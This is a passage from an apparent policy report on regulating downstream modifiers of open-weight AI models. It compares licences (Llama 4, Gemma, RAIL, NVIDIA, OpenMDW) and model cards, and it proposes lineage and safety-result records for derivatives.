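*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares the main options for governments. They can place duties on modifiers, require the original developers to deal with the risks of modification, or rely on softer tools such as liability law and voluntary guidance.

Direct duties put responsibility on the person who made the change, who is best placed to test it. But many modifiers are individuals or small firms, and a heavy testing duty might stop people from publishing useful models. Around 200 new Qwen derivatives also appear each day, too many for a regulator to examine individually.

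Duties on original developers involve far fewer organisations than duties on modifiers. Developers can limit which modifications their own services allow, test for hostile fine-tuning before release, or withhold the weights. But they can't check each derivative once the weights are public, and making them liable for every one could discourage them from publishing weights. Williams and colleagues expect some regulation of original developers to be necessary. They think direct duties on modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

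Softer tools cost less but work slowly. A victim may struggle to prove that quantization, rather than the original training, caused a harmful answer. Developers can also put conditions in their licences, but someone has to enforce them. Hacker and Holweg suggest a public database of models and modifications, which would at least help investigators find a derivative's parent model.

These options can be combined, and direct duties need not apply to everyone equally. Longpre and colleagues found that three intermediaries accounted for over a fifth of downloads of recent models, so a duty to run a short refusal comparison would reach a large share of users even if it applied only to such organisations. Regulators could also set the amount of testing by the type of change and its likely effect, as the FDA does with its three levels for reformulated tablets. But regulators have decades of experience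 with tablet fillers, while the evidence on quantized and fine-tuned models is only a few years old and does not yet support a reliable list of harmless changes.

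## What do model licences and model cards pass on to the next user?

Many licences pass on restrictions on a model's use, but hardly any require anyone who changes the model to test the new version. A derivative can therefore comply with its parent's licence even if nobody has checked whether it still refuses harmful requests. Model cards could state which of the parent's safety results still apply, but few identify the parent and the changes precisely enough to do this.

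A licence sets the conditions under which a developer lets other people copy, change and share its model. It can apply to almost everyone who modifies the model, including the many people who have no duty under the EU's AI Act to test the result.

### What the licences require

Some AI companies write their own licences, such as Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Anyone can adopt one of the responsible AI licences (RAILs), which ban a list of harmful uses. One of them, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, covers the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAILs on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face and open-source licences on 61.5%.

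The most common open-source licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, were meant for ordinary software. They let people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep certain notices. OpenMDW is a newer permissive licence designed for AI models. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) submits the latest version of OpenMDW to the Open Source Initiative, which decides whether licences count as open source. The chipmaker NVIDIA has used a licence with a clause about safeguards and a later one without it.

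| Licence | Does it cover a model distilled from the parent? | Limits on use | Must changes be declared? | Must safeguards be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Partly: its name must begin with "Llama" | Meta's use policy | No | Bans intentional removal |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Yes | Google's use policy | Yes | No clause in the terms themselves |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Yes | List of banned uses | Yes | No |
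| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Not mentioned for most models | NVIDIA's ethics terms | No | Yes, or replaced with similar ones |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | Not mentioned | None | No | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned | None | Yes | No |
| MIT | Not mentioned | None | No | No |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | No | None | No | No |

None of these licences requires anyone to repeat a safety test.

The Gemma terms have one of the broadest definitions of a derivative. They include any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights. Anyone who shares such a model must make Google's use limits an enforceable part of their own terms. Open RAIL-M has the same requirement and almost the same definition. OpenMDW places no conditions on outputs, so someone who trains a new model on them has no obligations under the licence to the original model's developer.

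Meta's naming rule at least lets users of a distilled model see where some of its behaviour came from. By contrast, Google's *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines* tells developers not to use "gemma" as part of a model's name, but to put it later in the repository path or in the description.

#### Clauses about safeguards

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids intentionally removing safety measures. Someone who accidentally removes a model's refusals by quantizing it has probably not broken this rule. The policy also requires developers to tell end users about any known dangers of their AI system, but a developer who never tests a derivative may not know of any.

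Meta lets developers fine-tune Llama 4 for languages beyond the 12 it officially supports, provided they follow the licence and the use policy. Neither document requires a safety test in the new language.

NVIDIA's October 2025 licence came closest to an equivalence rule. It automatically ended a user's rights if they disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The version of this clause that NVIDIA used in April 2025 made no exception for a substitute.

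Suppose a developer quantized one of these models and its refusal rate fell from 95% to 60%. The licence defines the model to include its learned weights, so trained-in refusals could plausibly count as a guardrail contained in the model. In that case the developer has lost the right to use the model, even if the damage was accidental and unnoticed, but the developer keeps that right if the clause covers only separate filters and similar controls. The licence doesn't specify which reading is correct or how to measure whether a substitute is "substantially similar". The clause gave developers a reason to test but did not require them to.

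Licences mention responsibility for checking a model mainly to protect whoever released it. Under OpenMDW, for example, the recipient is "solely responsible" for any due diligence or investigation of the model. A recipient who skips the investigation bears the risk but doesn't breach the licence.

### Newer models have fewer conditions

When Google released the first Gemma models, its *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) presented the ban on harmful uses as part of its commitment to responsible AI. Two years later, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* describes the licence change as a response to feedback and a way to support developers "without restrictive barriers".

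Other companies made similar changes in 2026. In April, NVIDIA (2026) published a new licence without the guardrail clause or the ethics terms, although the older licence is still on its website. In May, NVIDIA said it would use the OpenMDW licence for future releases in four of its model families, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which maintains that licence. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model, under Apache 2.0.

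Longpre and colleagues found that the recent trend had been the opposite, with openly licensed models losing their share of downloads, mainly to models whose licences include use policies. Their data end in 2025, too early to show whether the new licences have reversed this.

Apache 2.0 requires people who share modified files to state prominently that they changed them. Dolan points out that OpenMDW has no such requirement, and NVIDIA's April 2026 licence doesn't either. This makes it harder to work out whether a parent model's safety results apply. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) recommends one version of the model for building quantized variants, but its OpenMDW licence only requires the people who build them to keep the licence and the existing notices.

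#### The open-source objection to use limits

The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences from discriminating against any field of endeavour, so a licence that bans military or medical uses can't be open source.

Supporters of this rule object to letting a company decide who can use a model and for what. Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* criticizes licences that exclude groups of users or types of use. Meta's licence for Llama 4 has exclusions that go well beyond dangerous uses. It gives companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Companies also ban different things, so someone who combines several models may have to follow several sets of restrictions.

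These are good arguments against limits on use, but they don't apply to a duty to declare changes. Apache 2.0 imposes such a duty and is an approved open-source licence. A licence could probably also require that every copy of a model include its safety record, without restricting anyone's field of work.

### Why use policies are hard to enforce

A use policy might do little even where a developer has one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found a use policy for 106 of them, or 21.2%, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. They give several reasons why the policies are hard to enforce:

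- Users may never have agreed to the policy. An open-source licence grants rights without needing anyone's consent, but a policy that takes rights away generally does need it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- Users may never have seen the policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it.
- The licence may override the policy. Most popular Qwen models use Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without limits on use, so the two documents conflict.
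- The developer seldom knows what people do with a model on their own computers, and so can't detect most violations.

Most model licences are copyright licences, and copyright generally requires a human author. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a training program produces. If it doesn't, a developer may have little legal basis for imposing conditions on people who got the weights from someone else.

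Chae and colleagues propose adding a use policy to a revised version of Apache 2.0, so that the developer could end the licence immediately after a serious violation. This would remove the conflict between policy and licence, but the new licence would no longer meet the open-source definition. Developers would still have trouble detecting violations. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits won't be enough and suggest that hosting platforms remove or hide models repeatedly linked to misuse.

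### Terms disappear along the way

Even clear terms often fail to reach the next user. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent models and their derivatives across Hugging Face, and found an order in which 84% of the changes from parent to derivative ran the same way, from restrictive and commercial licences towards permissive ones. Seven of the first eight licences in that order were Gemma, Llama, OpenRAIL or similar licences. Many of the licence changes may violate the parent's terms, since Google, for example, requires anyone who shares a Gemma derivative to include a copy of its agreement.

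More terms disappear when developers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from models to the software projects that use them:

| Type of licence on the model | Projects that kept the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (changed versions must stay under the same licence) | 25.3% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% |
| Written for machine learning | 0.4% |

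These figures probably overstate the number of violations, because a project's licence may cover only its own code. Its developers could release that code permissively and still respect the model's terms. But someone who reads only the project's licence would not learn about the model's use limits.

A single licence label can also be incomplete. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models are under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models that supplied their weights. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* offers a model developed by Z.ai under NVIDIA's own agreement and lists the MIT licence only as additional information.

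### Why it is hard to trace a model's history

To know which safety results might apply, a user needs to know how the derivative was made. Hugging Face lets uploaders record this as the reuse method, the operation that produced the model, such as fine-tuning or quantization. However, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found that uploaders leave more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty.

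Ajibode and colleagues tried to fill the gaps from evidence in the models' repositories. The settings listed in a model's configuration file tend to change when someone modifies the model. Derivatives often lose general settings, such as temperature, and gain specific ones, such as those for quantization. Using a dataset of 317,133 language models, the researchers trained classifiers to infer the missing details from the names of these settings and from the repository's tags.

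They then looked at the sequence of operations that led to each model, such as fine-tuning followed by quantization. With only the declared information, they could trace 31,795 chains, which followed 76 distinct patterns. After the classifiers filled in the missing methods, they could trace 131,788 chains with 155 patterns, of which 86 had been invisible before. (Seven of the original patterns disappeared, presumably because the newly labelled steps made them part of longer ones.)

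Fine-tuning was the most under-reported operation, and many models that had seemed to come from a single merge turned out to have a longer history. These omissions could easily mislead someone who relies on a parent model's results. For example, if a card says only that a model is a merge of two others, a reader might look up the safety results of the well-known models those two came from, without realising that someone had fine-tuned one of the two before the merge and never tested the result.

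The recovered histories are predictions, so some of the 86 patterns may be mistakes. The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends heavily on the training data, so knowing the operations is not enough. A student's configuration file is unlikely to identify the teacher, because the student usually gets its structure from the model that supplied its weights.

### What model cards contain

Nearly all popular models have a card. Chae and colleagues found one for 498 of their 500 models, and they report safety-specific fields in 376 (75.2%). The 75.2% figure probably overstates how many cards contain useful safety information, because it appears to come from a search for keywords that include "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". These words can easily appear in a card that doesn't discuss safety.

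Where cards discuss safety, they often contain only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining what the developer tested or how the model failed. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The amount of safety information depended mainly on the developer, with more in cards from Meta and Google than in those for Qwen. Laufer and colleagues found that cards also get shorter and rely more on templates from parent to derivative, so information is lost where readers need more of it.

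Even when a large company releases quantized files alongside the full model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, users may not get separate safety scores for them. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives scores for two safety tests of the model, including a 28.4% success rate for attacks on it as an agent. It gives no separate scores for the quantized files, so users can't tell from it whether the 28.4% still applies to those files.

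#### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues designed a separate safety card for open-weight models. It has fields for the exact version of the parent model, any merging, and any other model that supplied training data or feedback, even if none of its weights were used. The developer also describes how they trained the model to behave safely and how the model responds to direct harmful requests, role-play and jailbreaks. For these tests, the developer gives the number of prompts, the judge and the date. The card also has boxes to tick if the developer compared the model's safety with its parent's.

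The card warns that its results apply only to the release tested and do not automatically transfer to derivatives. Developers of derivatives can refer to the parent's card but are not supposed to copy it. They are asked to mark which sections remain valid and which need a new evaluation, so readers can see which of the parent's results the developer relies on.

This would be much better than current practice, but the template has no field for numerical precision, even though quantization is one of the most common changes. Its benchmark section is also optional, so the maker of a derivative might have no detailed scores from the parent model to compare with.

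The recommended minimum after fine-tuning is a spot check, which can miss a substantial loss of safety. Suppose a parent model refuses 95% of harmful requests and its derivative refuses 85%. On 20 prompts, the parent would fail once on average. The derivative would have about an 18% chance of failing no more than once, which would make it look at least as safe as the parent.

The proposal's licence also would not require safety testing. The revised Apache licence would require people who share a derivative to state in its model card that they changed the model, but the instruction to repeat safety tests appears only in the card template, which is optional.

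### What a card would have to record

For a reader to work out whether a parent's result applies, a card would need to record:

1. The exact parent, by repository, revision and file hash. If an earlier ancestor had the full safety evaluation, the card should identify that model too.
2. Every change since that evaluation, in order, with the software, settings and data used. This includes any calibration sample and any teacher model.
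3. The exact derivative, including its precision, prompt template, filters and serving software.
4. Each of the parent's safety results, with the artifact tested, the prompts, the judge and the scoring rule.
5. Whether the developer of the derivative is relying on each result, has replaced it with a new one, or doesn't know if it still holds, and why.

The last item needs a separate answer for each finding. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on conversations between patients and doctors, then quantizes it to 4 bits. Part of its card might look like this:

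| Parent's finding | Parent's result | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot seriously help with biological weapons | Below the threshold even after hostile fine-tuning | Carried over | Much less training, with nothing about pathogens |
| Refuses plainly harmful requests | 98% | Replaced: 91% | Same 2,000 prompts, judge and settings |
| Withstands known jailbreaks | 90% | Unknown | Not tested |
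| Output filter blocks dangerous answers | 99% | Does not apply | The release has no filter |

A hospital could see from this that it needs its own jailbreak test and filter. Repeating the parent model's four scores on the card would be misleading, but omitting them all would leave out the biological-weapons result, which is still useful.

A developer could still report results selectively or carry over a finding without good reason. The hashes and prompts would let others repeat the comparison, at least where the prompts are public. Chae and colleagues also suggest that developers sign their cards cryptographically and that platforms automatically pass lineage information to derivatives.

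Software can already record much of a derivative's history. The Muse Glimmer announcement includes instructions for an AI agent that finds or makes a quantized copy of the model and runs it locally. The agent has to record the repository, revision, filenames and type of quantization, then check that the copy gives a correct answer. The instructions don't include a refusal test, but a developer could add one at the same step and save the result in the same record.
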